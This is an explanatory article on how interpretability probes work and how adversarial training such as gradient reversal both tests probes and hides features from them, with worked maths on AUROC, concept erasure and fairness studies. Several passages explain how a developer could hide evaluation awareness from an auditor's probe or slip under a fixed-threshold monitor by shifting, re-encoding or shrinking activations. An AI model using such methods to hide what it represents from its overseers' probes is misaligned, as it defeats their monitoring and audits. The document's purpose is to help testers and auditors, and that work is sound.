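# How adversarial training tests interpretability probes and hides features from them

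## Probes, adversarial training and its two uses

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the numbers a neural network computes internally. The property can concern the input, such as whether a text mentions a country, or what the network is doing with it, such as whether its answer is a lie. Researchers fit probes to learn what a network represents, and AI companies now run them on live traffic to catch misuse. Adversarial training is any training in which one part of a system improves against an opponent that works to make it fail. When the opponent attacks the probe from outside, the training shows how well the probe withstands attack. When the opponent is the network that the probe reads, the network may still have the feature after training even though the probe no longer finds it.

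### Activations and the probes that read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, which often has thousands of entries. A person can rarely interpret a single entry, but the whole vector contains the information that later layers use. A probe tests whether a particular piece of information is in that vector.

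Fitting a probe requires labelled examples. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents that it is being tested, which *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) studies with linear probes. The auditor collects prompts from tests, labelled 1, and prompts from ordinary use, labelled 0, then runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. An optimiser adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, so that the probe's scores match the labels as closely as possible.

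A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be what the auditor intended. The evaluation-awareness researchers therefore split their training data evenly between the answer options A and B, because a probe might otherwise have scored well by tracking the letter.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation $x$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

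All activations with the same score lie on a flat surface, so the boundary between "flag" and "don't flag" is flat. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) classify a whole text by averaging the weighted sum over its tokens, adding the constant $b$ and squashing the result into the range from 0 to 1. They flag the text if the final number exceeds a threshold.

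A nonlinear probe has a curved boundary. It might pass the activation through a small neural network first, or include squares and products of the entries. For example, suppose that along one axis, examples with a property sit at 0 and examples without it sit at −2 and +2. No single cut separates 0 from both other values, but squaring the values gives 0 and 4, which a cut at 1 separates. The failure of a linear probe therefore rules out only a linear encoding.

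Nonlinear probes are also harder to train reliably. Kramár and colleagues found that probe quality varied considerably with the random starting weights, especially for nonlinear probes, and they got better probes by training many and selecting among them. So one probe's failure to find a feature is weak evidence that the feature is absent.

### From scores to error rates

A probe outputs a score, and someone must choose the threshold at which the score counts as an alarm. At that threshold, the true positive rate is the share of positive examples the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negative examples it flags.

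Suppose a probe gives four positive examples scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and five negative ones scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three positives and one negative, so its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 20%. These rates are 50% and 0% at a threshold of 0.75, and 100% and 40% at a threshold of 0.3.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

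$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

The nine examples make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one positive and one negative example. The positive example scores higher in 17 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A probe that guesses at random gets 0.5.

People quote AUROC because it is a single number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. For the same reason, it can be high even when a probe is useless at the threshold an operator needs. If six of 100 negative examples score higher than every positive example and the other 94 score lower than every positive, the AUROC is 0.94. But an operator who can tolerate at most five false alarms on those examples must set the threshold above all the positives, so the probe detects no positives.

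A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many positives at its alarm threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used activations to predict whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool result it had just read. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance and meant to hold false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases, so this result signals a problem but doesn't reliably estimate the detection rate. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with the visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but caught only 64% and 72% of the positives at their 5% thresholds.

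A monitor's false positive rate also depends on the unit of counting. If a harmless task gives the monitor ten independent chances to raise an alarm, a 5% false positive rate per chance becomes $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, per task. Gao calculates that it takes 59 independent negative examples to show with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false positives to 5%, but this doesn't show how many true positives the threshold still catches.

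### Why developers monitor with probes, and what an audit adds

The main advantage of probes is their low cost. A developer can have a second language model read every conversation, but this may double the bill if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe uses activations that the first model has already computed while answering, so the only added cost is the probe's own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues put the saving over a language-model monitor at more than 10,000-fold.

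*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses a linear probe to screen every exchange with the model. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which needs more computation because it combines a probe with a separate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user's request, so the first threshold can be low. The system used about an eighth as much computation as a two-stage system without probes. In a trial on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

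Probes use less compute than a text monitor only when the model's own activations are already available. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also tested probes on text that other models had written, which meant running the text through a 32-billion-parameter model to get activations. Because this requires another full pass through a large network, the probes lose their advantage.

A second, more ambitious argument for reading internals is that activations might reveal things about a model's behaviour that its text does not. The evidence for this is thinner. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to tell whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. The monitors used either the original computation or a replay in which the researchers had paraphrased the text, changed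 its formatting or added a system prompt. They were small trainable add-ons that read the whole conversation, so they were more flexible than a probe on one layer. Monitors using the original computation always performed better, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best replay. The gain was larger on examples where paraphrasing changed what the model did. So far, the case for probes as monitors rests more on their low running cost than on access to information missing from the text.

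Auditing requires more of a probe than monitoring does. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives. A probe-based audit is a similar investigation that uses probe results as evidence about what a model represents or will do. When a monitor flags an exchange, someone can read it. An auditor, however, often wants to draw a conclusion from the absence of a flag. If an evaluation-awareness probe stays low throughout a safety test, the auditor would like to conclude that the model did not recognize the test as a test, and so behaved as it would have outside one. That inference is sound only if the probe is good at detecting evaluation awareness in this particular model, after whatever training the model has had.

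### Two things called adversarial training

In the first sense, the opponent alters inputs, rewording a request or placing it in a story until the probe's score drops below the threshold. The developer then refits the probe on the altered inputs so that it detects them next time. The network being probed does not change.

In the second sense, training adjusts the network's weights so that the probe's score falls or comes out wrong. The probe may be frozen, with its weights fixed, or refitted as the network changes. Training against a refitted probe often uses a gradient reversal layer, which passes activations forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so that the network's weights move in the direction that makes the probe worse.

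| What adapts | Who would do it | What the result tells a tester |
|---|---|---|
| The input | An attacker, or a red team imitating one | How often altered inputs get past this probe, for a given effort |
| The probe, refitted on altered inputs | The developer of the monitor | Whether refitting helps, provided the tester tries attacks that were not in the refit |
| The network, against a frozen probe | A developer who wants better behaviour; someone with a feature to hide; a tester working on a copy | Whether the network can satisfy this probe. The probe's low score is no longer evidence that the feature has gone |
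| The network and the probe, by turns | A developer who wants better behaviour; an engineer removing gender from a hiring model | Whether probes of this type can keep up. Only a fresh probe, fitted afterwards, can check what remains |

Papers and product descriptions use "adversarial training" for all four rows, so a claim that a probe "survived adversarial training" means little until the reader knows which row it refers to. A probe that has withstood a thousand hostile prompts may still fail on a network whose weights were trained against it. Training against a probe also doesn't imply bad intent. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe scores to make models less harmful and more honest, which worked when the probes were continuously updated but failed when they were frozen.

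### Checking a probe and hiding from one

In a 2026 post, Igor Pereverzev observed that some people use gradient reversal to check whether their own probe will withstand attack, while others use it to hide a feature from somebody else's probe. The post was about a puzzle set by BlueDot, which had trained a small text model on eight features and asked entrants to find the one that the model did not represent linearly. Pereverzev used gradient reversal for the last task, which was to train a model with an even stranger representation.

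Adversarial training can involve the same computation whether it is used to test a probe or to hide a feature from it. The two uses differ mostly in what people record and disclose. A tester trains a copy of the network, knows the feature is still there because the copy still does the task that needs it, and records that the probe missed it. Someone hiding the feature releases the copy without disclosing how it was trained.

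Adversarial training can also have the legitimate goal of hiding a feature. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, are motivated by automated decisions about credit, insurance and hiring, which should not depend on a person's race or gender. Leaving the attribute out of the input isn't enough, because other features predict it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, demonstrate this on 24,000 synthetic CVs. A classifier identified the applicant's gender at least 97% of the time from the original biographies, and still did so 75% to 80% of the time after names, pronouns and titles were deleted. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

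They then trained a hiring-score model with gradient reversal, so that its internal representation would predict suitability but not gender. They deliberately biased the training scores, since historical scores tend to be biased. For example, with the text encoder RoBERTa and the original biographies, the ordinary model's top 100 included 35% of the women who belonged there on unbiased scores, while the adversarially trained model's included 69%. The figure for men stayed at 90%. The gap between men and women narrowed with all nine text encoders. Overall, though, deleting gendered words from the text improved fairness more than gradient reversal did, and adding gradient reversal after deleting them gave mixed results.

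These numbers describe the model's output scores, not how much information about gender remains inside it. Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute *leaked* if someone can train a classifier to predict it from the representation better than chance, and *guarded* if nobody can. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) checks for leakage in models for tabular data by suppressing sensitive attributes with an adversarial objective and then fitting probes to the result.

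A developer can run the same procedure with "this is a test" in place of gender, and the auditor's evaluation-awareness probe then detects nothing. The hiring model raises a similar problem. If a regulator probes it for gender and gets a chance-level score, the information may be gone, or it may have taken a form that the probe cannot read. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, so the regulator also needs to know what the developer trained against.

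Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers its model Claude Mythos Preview, states that the company does not train against monitoring based on activations or on the model's written reasoning. It lists two exceptions, both concerning the written reasoning. Anthropic compares its outermost layer of oversight to the test set in machine learning, the data that developers keep out of training so that results on it stay informative. Developers may fix a problem they find there, but they tune the fix on a separate evaluation and train on data different from both.

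## What training against a probe does to a feature

To train a network against a probe, a developer first splits the network at the layer the probe reads. The layers up to that point form the encoder $h$, which turns an input $x$ into an activation $h(x)$. The remaining layers form the task head $c$, which turns the activation into an answer. The probe becomes the adversary $a$, which predicts a property $z$ from the same activation. In the hiring model, the task label $y$ is the applicant's suitability and $z$ is the applicant's gender.

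Every prediction has a loss $L$, which is small when the prediction matches the label. The usual choice is the logistic loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong one.

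Elazar and Goldberg describe the training as two minimisations, which look like this with a weighting factor $\lambda$ written out:

$$\min_{a}\; L(a(h(x)), z)$$

$$\min_{h,\,c}\; L(c(h(x)), y) - \lambda\, L(a(h(x)), z)$$

The first update adjusts only the adversary's weights, so that the adversary predicts $z$ better. The second adjusts the encoder and the task head to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's loss. If the probe is frozen, only the second update is used.

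### One gradient reversal step

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a way to run both minimisations in one ordinary training step. They wanted a classifier trained on one collection of labelled images, such as synthetic ones, to work on a second, unlabelled collection. Their $z$ was therefore the collection an image came from.

Their gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights of its own. Once the task head and the adversary have made their predictions, backpropagation works from the two losses back towards the input, calculating the gradient, which is how much each loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The adversary and the task head each move their weights to lower their own loss. When the adversary's gradient reaches the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$ before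 passing it to the encoder. With step size $\mu$, the three updates are:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \mu \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_a}, \qquad \theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c - \mu \frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_c}, \qquad \theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \mu \left( \frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_h} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_h} \right)$$

For example, take an input with $z = 1$ whose activation is the single number $h = 1$. The adversary multiplies $h$ by a weight $w = 1$ and applies a sigmoid, which gives a probability of 0.73. The gradient of its loss is −0.27 with respect to both $w$ and $h$, so raising either would improve the prediction. With $\mu = \lambda = 1$, $w$ rises to 1.27. The reversal layer turns the gradient for $h$ into +0.27, so the encoder lowers $h$. If the encoder could change $h$ directly, and the task loss did not depend on $h$,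 then $h$ would fall to 0.73. The predicted probability would then fall to 0.72, because the decrease in $h$ outweighs the increase in $w$.

The factor $\lambda$ sets how much task performance training gives up to weaken the adversary. At $\lambda = 0$, the encoder trains as if the adversary were absent. Elazar and Goldberg tried values from 0.5 to 5 and found that above 5, training became extremely unstable and task accuracy never rose above the 50% expected from guessing.

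The same value of $\lambda$ can have different effects in different papers. Ganin and Lempitsky's $\lambda$ scales only the gradient that reaches the encoder, so it doesn't slow the adversary's learning. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the gradient reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and $\lambda$ weights the adversary's whole loss, so a small $\lambda$ also slows the adversary. An auditor therefore needs both the formula and the value of $\lambda$ to judge how strong the adversary was.

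### Scores below chance

The second minimisation rewards any rise in the adversary's loss, even past 0.693, where the adversary does worse than guessing. But a probe that is reliably wrong reveals as much about the feature as an accurate one, because flipping its answers makes it accurate. Flipping turns 10% accuracy into 90%, and an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9.

*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) measures how much an adversary can infer about an attribute, and gives the maximum score of 1 both to an adversary that always predicts the attribute correctly and to one that always predicts its opposite. *Ethical Adversaries* (2020) warns that, in the worst case, gradient reversal drives the shared layers to the "opposite optimum", where the adversary always predicts the opposite.

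An adversary that is still being updated soon corrects below-chance accuracy, because reversing the sign of its weights lowers its loss. So if a probe stays well below chance, it was probably frozen or learning too slowly to keep up with the encoder. A logistic loss that stays above 0.693 on balanced classes is a similar warning sign, since predicting 50% for every input would give a lower loss.

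With three or more classes, knowing that the adversary's answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one, but its output can still be informative. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) compares two outputs for an example whose correct class is the first of three. One gives the classes probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50, and the other gives each 0.33. The adversary's loss is the same for both, but the first output reveals more. Roy and Boddeti therefore train the encoder to push the adversary's output towards equal probabilities instead of towards error. This removes the incentive to make the adversary confidently wrong, but equal probabilities show only that this particular adversary has failed.

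### Erasure, shift and re-encoding

Suppose the activation has two entries, and the original probe reads only the first. Before training, the activation is (1, 0) when $z = 1$ and (−1, 0) when $z = 0$. Training can bring this probe down to chance in three ways:

| Outcome | Activation if $z = 1$ | Activation if $z = 0$ | Original probe, frozen | Fresh linear probe | Fresh nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
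| Before training | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | Detects $z$ | Detects $z$ | Detects $z$ |
| Complete erasure | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Shift | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | Chance | Detects $z$ | Detects $z$ |
| Re-encoding | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) or (1, 0), equally often | Chance | Chance | Detects $z$ |

Complete erasure gives the activations the same distribution for both values of $z$, so no probe can do better than guessing. Erasure in the weaker sense only requires that probes in a stated class can't do better than guessing. In this sense, the re-encoded feature is also erased for linear probes fitted with logistic loss.

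A shift moves the feature to where the frozen probe no longer detects it, but refitting the probe finds it again. Training can also evade a monitor with a fixed threshold simply by shrinking the activations. If a linear probe has no bias term and training halves every activation, its scores halve too. Examples that used to trigger an alarm may then fall below the threshold, even though their ranking and the AUROC are unchanged.

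Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) closed a similar loophole in *Deep Concept Removal*. They refitted a linear probe during training and penalised the size of its weights, since large weights don't help the probe if the concept is absent. But a network can also shrink those weights by scaling up its activations, without removing the concept. They prevented this with a normalisation layer that fixes the scale of the activations.

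Updating the adversary throughout training handles shifts in where a feature is encoded, because the adversary relearns the feature's location. This fits the earlier finding that training language models on probe scores worked when the probes were updated and failed when they were frozen. But the model can still erase the feature or re-encode it, and the objective favours re-encoding if the task needs the feature.

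To see why, suppose the task label $y$ is the same as $z$. Erasing the feature raises both losses to 0.693, so the second objective equals $0.693 - 0.693\lambda$. Re-encoding it raises only the adversary's loss, so the objective equals $-0.693\lambda$, which is lower by 0.693 for any $\lambda$. Re-encoding works this way only if the task head can decode the new form and the adversary cannot. That is plausible for a linear probe on a middle layer of a language model, since many nonlinear layers follow that layer. It is less plausible in Elazar and Goldberg's setup, where the task head and the adversary were small networks of the same design.

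### What the adversary's loss measures

An encrypted message contains everything that the original does, but someone without the key can read none of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure of information that depends on who is reading. They choose a class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear probes, and find the lowest average loss that any member can reach:

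$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid H) = \inf_{a \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln a(h)(z)\right]$$

Here $a(h)(z)$ is the probability that predictor $a$ gives to the correct value $z$ after reading the activation $h$. The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction that ignores the activation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid H)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information, which is all the information the activation contains about $z$. For any smaller class, it is only the part that its predictors can extract.

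The first minimisation in adversarial training searches for the adversary with the lowest loss. If it finds that adversary, the loss is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid H)$, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the class of probes set by the adversary's design. If the encoder raises this loss to its ceiling, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is zero and no probe in the class can extract the feature. The same holds for any smaller class contained in $\mathcal{V}$, so an encoder that defeats the best possible small neural network also defeats linear probes, provided the network can imitate them. It may not hold for larger or different classes. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a small neural network could still predict the sensitive attribute with an AUROC of 0.857 from features trained against one type of predictor.

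Guarantees of complete erasure need strong assumptions. *RESFL* (2025), which uses gradient reversal to protect private attributes, derives that training can raise the error rate of an attacker choosing among $K$ classes to $1 - 1/K$, the same as guessing. This assumes that the adversary's model class is universally expressive and that training finds the optimum.

Real adversaries can fail to meet the second assumption as well as the first. Elazar and Goldberg found leakage with a fresh classifier of the same design as their adversary, so the adversary had not reached the best performance possible within its class. The loss recorded during training is an upper bound on $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid H)$ for the training data, so it can understate how much information even a classifier in the adversary's own class could extract.

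Usable information can also grow from one layer to the next. Processing an activation never adds to its mutual information with $z$, but it can make that information easier to extract, as decryption does for a message. A linear probe that fails at one layer may therefore succeed at a later one. In a plain feedforward network, where each layer takes input only from the one before it, success at the later layer would show that the earlier layer already contained the feature.

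### A feature that linear probes miss

One number, $h$, is enough to represent the re-encoded feature in the table. It is −1 or +1 with equal probability when $z = 0$, and 0 when $z = 1$. The two classes are equally common.

The mean of $h$ is 0 in both classes. A linear probe scores each example as $wh + b$, so every positive example scores $b$ and every negative example scores $b - w$ or $b + w$. If $w$ is nonzero, each positive example scores above half the negatives and below the other half, so the AUROC is 0.5. If $w = 0$, all the scores are equal and the AUROC is also 0.5.

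The logistic loss leads to the same conclusion. With $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, the loss is 0.693 on each positive example, 0.313 on negatives at $h = -1$, and 1.313 on negatives at $h = +1$. The average is 0.753, which is worse than the 0.693 of a constant guess. No other weights bring the average below 0.693, because the loss is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards. Moving $w$ away from 0 raises the loss on negatives on one side by at least as much as it lowers the loss on the other. Fitting the probe therefore gives $w = 0$.

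Yet a linear probe with a well-chosen threshold, "$z = 1$ if $h$ is above −0.5", is right 75% of the time. It classifies all the positives and half the negatives correctly. It looks better by accuracy than by logistic loss because accuracy weights every mistake equally, while logistic loss penalizes the negatives at +1 more heavily for being far on the wrong side.

The AUROC misses the rule for a different reason: it averages over thresholds. At a threshold of −0.5, the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 50%. At +0.5, the false positive rate is still 50% but the true positive rate is 0%, which cancels out the good result at −0.5.

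But $h^2$ separates the classes perfectly, as squaring did for the values −2, 0 and +2 earlier. The usable information is zero bits for linear probes and one bit for quadratic probes.

If the activation were a single number $h$, a tester could find this by plotting its values. In an activation with thousands of entries, the tester would first need to know which direction to plot. A linear probe fitted with logistic loss doesn't reveal that direction, because its weights are zero.

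*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal means do not always force the AUROC to 0.5. Suppose $h$ is still 0 when $z = 1$, but when $z = 0$ it is −1 two-thirds of the time and +2 the rest. Both means are 0, but a positive example outscores a negative one two-thirds of the time, so scoring by $h$ itself gives an AUROC of 0.67. A probe fitted with logistic loss would again have a weight of zero, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

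### Erasing a feature by formula

The fitted probes fail in these examples because the classes have equal means. In *LEACE* (short for "least-squares concept erasure", 2023), Belrose and colleagues call a property linearly guarded if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. They proved in general that a property is linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same mean activation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between every entry of the activation and the class label.

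One direction of the proof uses the convexity argument from the example. For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's mean activation. If the class means are all equal, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so it can't do better than always guessing that output. For the other direction, if a constant guess is optimal under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the probe's weights must be zero, which requires the class means to be equal.

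The theorem turns linear erasure into a problem that a formula can solve:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here $x$ is the activation. $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that covary with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the class means equal. Among all edits of this linear type that equalize the means, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. In the worked example the covariance is already zero, so LEACE changes nothing and $h^2$ still determines $z$.

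Older methods also edit the activations of a finished network. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a linear classifier, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, but a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance. The failure of one nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence that others will fail.

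Ravfogel and colleagues also use the term "linearly guarded", but they define it by accuracy. A linear rule gets 75% on the worked example, so the example is not guarded by their definition, though it is by Belrose and colleagues' definition.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) presents spectral removal, which decomposes the covariance matrix to find the directions that covary most with the property, then deletes them. Deleting two directions was enough to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy on similar word vectors to 50.2%.

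| Method | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Linear guarding under every convex loss, on the data used to fit it | Means and covariances from one pass over the activations |
| Spectral removal | The same, if it deletes every direction that covaries with the property | One matrix decomposition, but a larger edit than LEACE's |
| INLP | None fixed in advance; it stops when new classifiers fail or the rounds run out | Many classifiers to fit, and one or more directions lost per round |
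| Adversarial training | Covers the adversary's class, which may be nonlinear, but only if the adversary is optimal | A training run with task labels and a $\lambda$ to tune |

Belrose and colleagues found LEACE about 100 times faster than RLACE, a method that erases linear information by solving an adversarial game with gradient descent. When they erased parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. For two classes, INLP's repeated rounds may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection based on the class means gave linear guarding comparable to 35 rounds of INLP.

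Erasing a feature at one layer doesn't keep it out of later ones, since a later layer can compute something like $h^2$ and make the feature linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in order, fitting each edit to activations already changed by the previous edits. Erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. Using spectral removal instead of LEACE raised the loss to 3.24, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to more damage to other features.

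Even for linear probes, LEACE's guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the formula. He et al. note that a linear probe fitted to the same data with logistic loss has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, so that score is not evidence that the guarantee holds on new data.

The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole, so it can fail within subgroups. Suppose that $y = 1$ for 75% of examples with $z = 1$ and for 25% of those with $z = 0$, and that $h = 2y - z$. The mean of $h$ is 0.5 for both values of $z$, so a linear probe fitted to all the data predicts $z$ no better than a constant. But among examples with $y = 1$, $h$ is 1 when $z = 1$ and 2 when $z = 0$, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them perfectly. He et al. prove that if $y$ and $z$ are associated, no edit can hide $z$ from linear probes both in the full dataset and within each class of $y$ while keeping any linear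 signal about $y$. In chest X-rays processed with LEACE, they could still detect chest tubes by comparing patients with the same diagnosis.

Adversarial training can also fail when the task and the property are correlated. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give the example of a network that compresses a profession feature and a gender feature into one number. One compression uses profession alone, and another mixes in gender. Both leave the gender adversary at 50% accuracy and the profession classifier at 100%. But the mixture separates the professions by a wider margin, so training selects it, and the final classifier depends on gender. They also prove that INLP can damage the task's features, because its classifiers may use any feature that correlates with the property.

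The main advantage of adversarial training is that its adversary can be nonlinear. Methods that erase a property with a formula have made less progress on nonlinear features. Shao and colleagues extend spectral removal to these features with kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two examples, but their method has to compare every pair of training examples. Belrose and colleagues report that erasure fitted with one kernel tends not to work against others. They conjecture that no practical method can protect a property from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, an activation could contain the property in encrypted form, which no feasible probe could read and no eraser could target.

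## Checking a removed attribute with a fresh probe

The adversary's score at the end of training describes a single opponent that was still learning. To find out what the representation still contains, a tester stops the training, freezes the encoder and fits a fresh probe to its activations:

1. Run labelled examples through the frozen encoder and save the activations.
2. Fit the fresh probe to some of these activations until its loss stops falling. The encoder no longer changes in response.
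3. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining examples.
4. Compare that accuracy with chance, with the adversary's final accuracy, and with a fresh probe on a copy of the network trained without an adversary.

If the fresh probe predicts the attribute more accurately than the adversary did, the training removed less of the attribute than the adversary's score suggested. The comparison with the ordinary copy shows how much the training did remove. The check takes little compute because the encoder runs only once per example.

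Fairness and privacy researchers have used this check the longest, but their early work relied on the adversary instead. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, reasoned that minimising the adversary's performance "ensures there is little or no information" about the sensitive attribute. This would be true if the adversary were the best possible one, and Elazar and Goldberg tested whether it was true in practice.

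### Race, gender and age in tweets

The first dataset labels each tweet with its author's probable race, estimated from location and wording, so the label is closely tied to dialect. The second has hand-labelled ages and genders for 436 Twitter users. Each network learned to predict either whether a tweet's emojis had been positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The researchers had deleted the emojis or mentions being predicted.

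The encoder was a recurrent network that turned each tweet into 300 numbers. The adversary and the fresh probe were both small neural networks with one hidden layer of 300 units. Both were trained on the same tweets (166,000 for race) and evaluated on the same 10,000 test tweets. Task labels and attributes were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

On the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%, but a fresh probe reached 56.0%. Without adversarial training, a fresh probe reached 64.5%, so the training had removed a little over half of the probe's accuracy above chance.

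The 56.0% is not a sampling accident. For a probe that guesses, the standard error of accuracy on 10,000 balanced examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005$$

or half a percentage point, so 56.0% is 12 standard errors above chance. This calculation treats the tweets as independent, and it says nothing about how much the result would vary between training runs.

The mention task gave similar results. Adversarial training lowered the fresh probe's accuracy from 71.5% to 63.1% for race, but only from 60.1% to 58.5% for gender and from 59.4% to 57.3% for age. Across all four pairs, the adversary's score was 5.0 to 9.2 points closer to chance than the fresh probe's.

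One possible explanation is that the encoder had memorised its training tweets and removed race only from those. Elazar and Goldberg ruled this out by fitting a probe to 90% of the training tweets and testing it on the other 10%, where its accuracy was 62.2%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe's accuracy was 59.7%, so the original test set had understated the leak.

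They then tried to strengthen the adversary. The table gives the fresh probe's accuracy, with scores below 50% counted as equally far above it:

| Adversary during training | Race (emoji task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard: 300 hidden units, $\lambda = 1$ | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger: 500 to 8,000 hidden units | 56.2–58.1% | 55.4–58.9% | 54.3–60.2% |
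| Other values of $\lambda$, from 0.5 to 5 | 56.8–60.2% | 54.9–57.8% | 53.2–58.5% |
| Two, three or five adversaries at once | 54.8–57.4% | 54.1–56.4% | 55.7–58.8% |

No setting brought the fresh probe's accuracy down to 50%, and none was best for every attribute. Two of the larger adversaries left age easier to read than no adversary did. Five adversaries at once worked best for race, but with ten the network couldn't learn the emoji task. The low end of each range also makes removal look somewhat better than it was, because it is the best of several runs on the same test tweets.

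### Why the training adversary misleads

At each step, the encoder only has to raise the current adversary's loss, which it can do by moving the feature instead of removing it. By the time the adversary learns the new location, the encoder may have moved the feature again.

A small example shows how far this can go. Suppose the activation is a single number, $+h$ for examples with $z = 1$ and $-h$ for examples with $z = 0$. The adversary multiplies it by a weight $w$, so it is right on every example when $wh$ is positive and wrong on every example when $wh$ is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, one gradient reversal step gives

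$$w \leftarrow w + \mu g h, \qquad h \leftarrow h - \mu g w$$

where $\mu$ is the step size and $g$ is the probability the adversary gives to the wrong label. Adding the squares of the new values gives $(1 + \mu^2 g^2)(h^2 + w^2)$, so $h^2 + w^2$ never shrinks, and the pair $(h, w)$ circles around zero. The adversary learns the sign of $h$, the encoder flips it, and the adversary has to learn the opposite sign. If $h$ and $w$ are small, the adversary is right about half the time. But $h$ is almost never exactly zero, so a fresh probe fitted at nearly any step would classify every example correctly.

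Giving the adversary more updates per step shortens the lag, but lag may not be the only problem. Elazar and Goldberg tried resetting the adversary's weights at intervals and letting it train for a while before the encoder began adjusting to it. Neither method worked better than the changes in the table.

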